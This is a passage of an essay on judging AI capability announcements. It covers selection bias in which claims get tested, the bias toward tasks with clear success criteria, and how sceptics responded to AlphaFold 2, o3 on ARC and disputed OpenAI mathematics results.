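If 300 of 1,000 announcements are true and outsiders pick 50 at random for the strict test from the earlier example, about 15 of the 50 will be true, and 13 of those will pass. Of the 35 false ones, perhaps one will pass. The public will hear about roughly 14 confirmed claims, nearly all true, while 70% of the 950 untested claims are false. If the developers had offered only their 50 safest claims for testing, a slightly larger share of the untested claims would be false.

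This is a problem because failures attract less attention, and a developer can often avoid a test it expects to fail. If the public also heard about the 36 that failed, the pass rate would be a good guide to the whole group.

The selection also favours tasks with a clear rule for success, because tests of them are the easiest to trust. Such a rule also makes a task easier to train for, because a program can score its own practice attempts automatically. AlphaGo could play against itself as often as DeepMind liked, and AlphaFold 2 could compare its predictions with a large public archive of structures. Nobody can score medical advice or project management so easily. The abilities with the best evidence may therefore be the ones at which AI is unusually good, so these results don't justify expecting the same success elsewhere.

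Recent progress weakens this last point somewhat. General-purpose models have progressed from giving final answers to writing full proofs, and then to working on open research problems, without a separate program for each. But mathematics has unusually clear standards of success, so these results extend the range of confirmed abilities less than they might seem to.

The two arguments are compatible. A few counterexamples are enough for the first, which refutes the belief that AI announcements are always hype. The second, the selected-survivors argument, is about how often untested announcements are true, which no number of famous successes can establish without a count of the failures. It is therefore the better guide to a new claim that nobody outside the company has tested.

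### How the sceptics responded

Suspicion that AlphaFold 2's results involved cheating faded once the model had solved a structure that nobody could have copied. People then disagreed about what the result meant. Some objected that a real solution would require understanding, or would have to work from a single sequence without related ones, but Lupas and colleagues thought that both objections "boil down to semantics". Asked whether the advance was hype, they answered "definitely no". They were right about the scores, but the objection about related sequences matters in practice, because proteins with few known relatives have remained hard enough to predict for CASP to seek them out in 2026.

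ARC Prize had long held that language models only retrieve and apply patterns they have stored. In response to o3, it wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". It kept its view of older models, maintaining that no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 do the same. It also predicted that o3 would struggle with ARC-AGI-2. That prediction could have failed, but the released model's score confirmed it. This makes ARC Prize's explanation, that o3 worked in a new way, look less like an excuse, even though outsiders couldn't examine the model.

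It also said it would change its mind about general intelligence once people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra brought this point closer by scoring nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 six months after that test came out. ARC-AGI-4 will be another attempt to find such tasks.

Mathematicians and AI researchers have quickly criticised claims that went too far. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the mistaken announcement about the Erdős problems embarrassing, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it. Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI's own researchers deleted or corrected their posts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised by the linked errors in the October 2026 manuscripts and suspected that people would find more.

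The reaction to the refutation three weeks later was different. A writer on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists who had spent their careers with such hypotheses, considered it safe to assume that this one was false without having personally verified the proof. Friedman likewise believes Lean-checked results in general, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied the arguments himself. No blind test could meet that standard, because he wants to understand why a theorem is true as well as have good reason to believe it.
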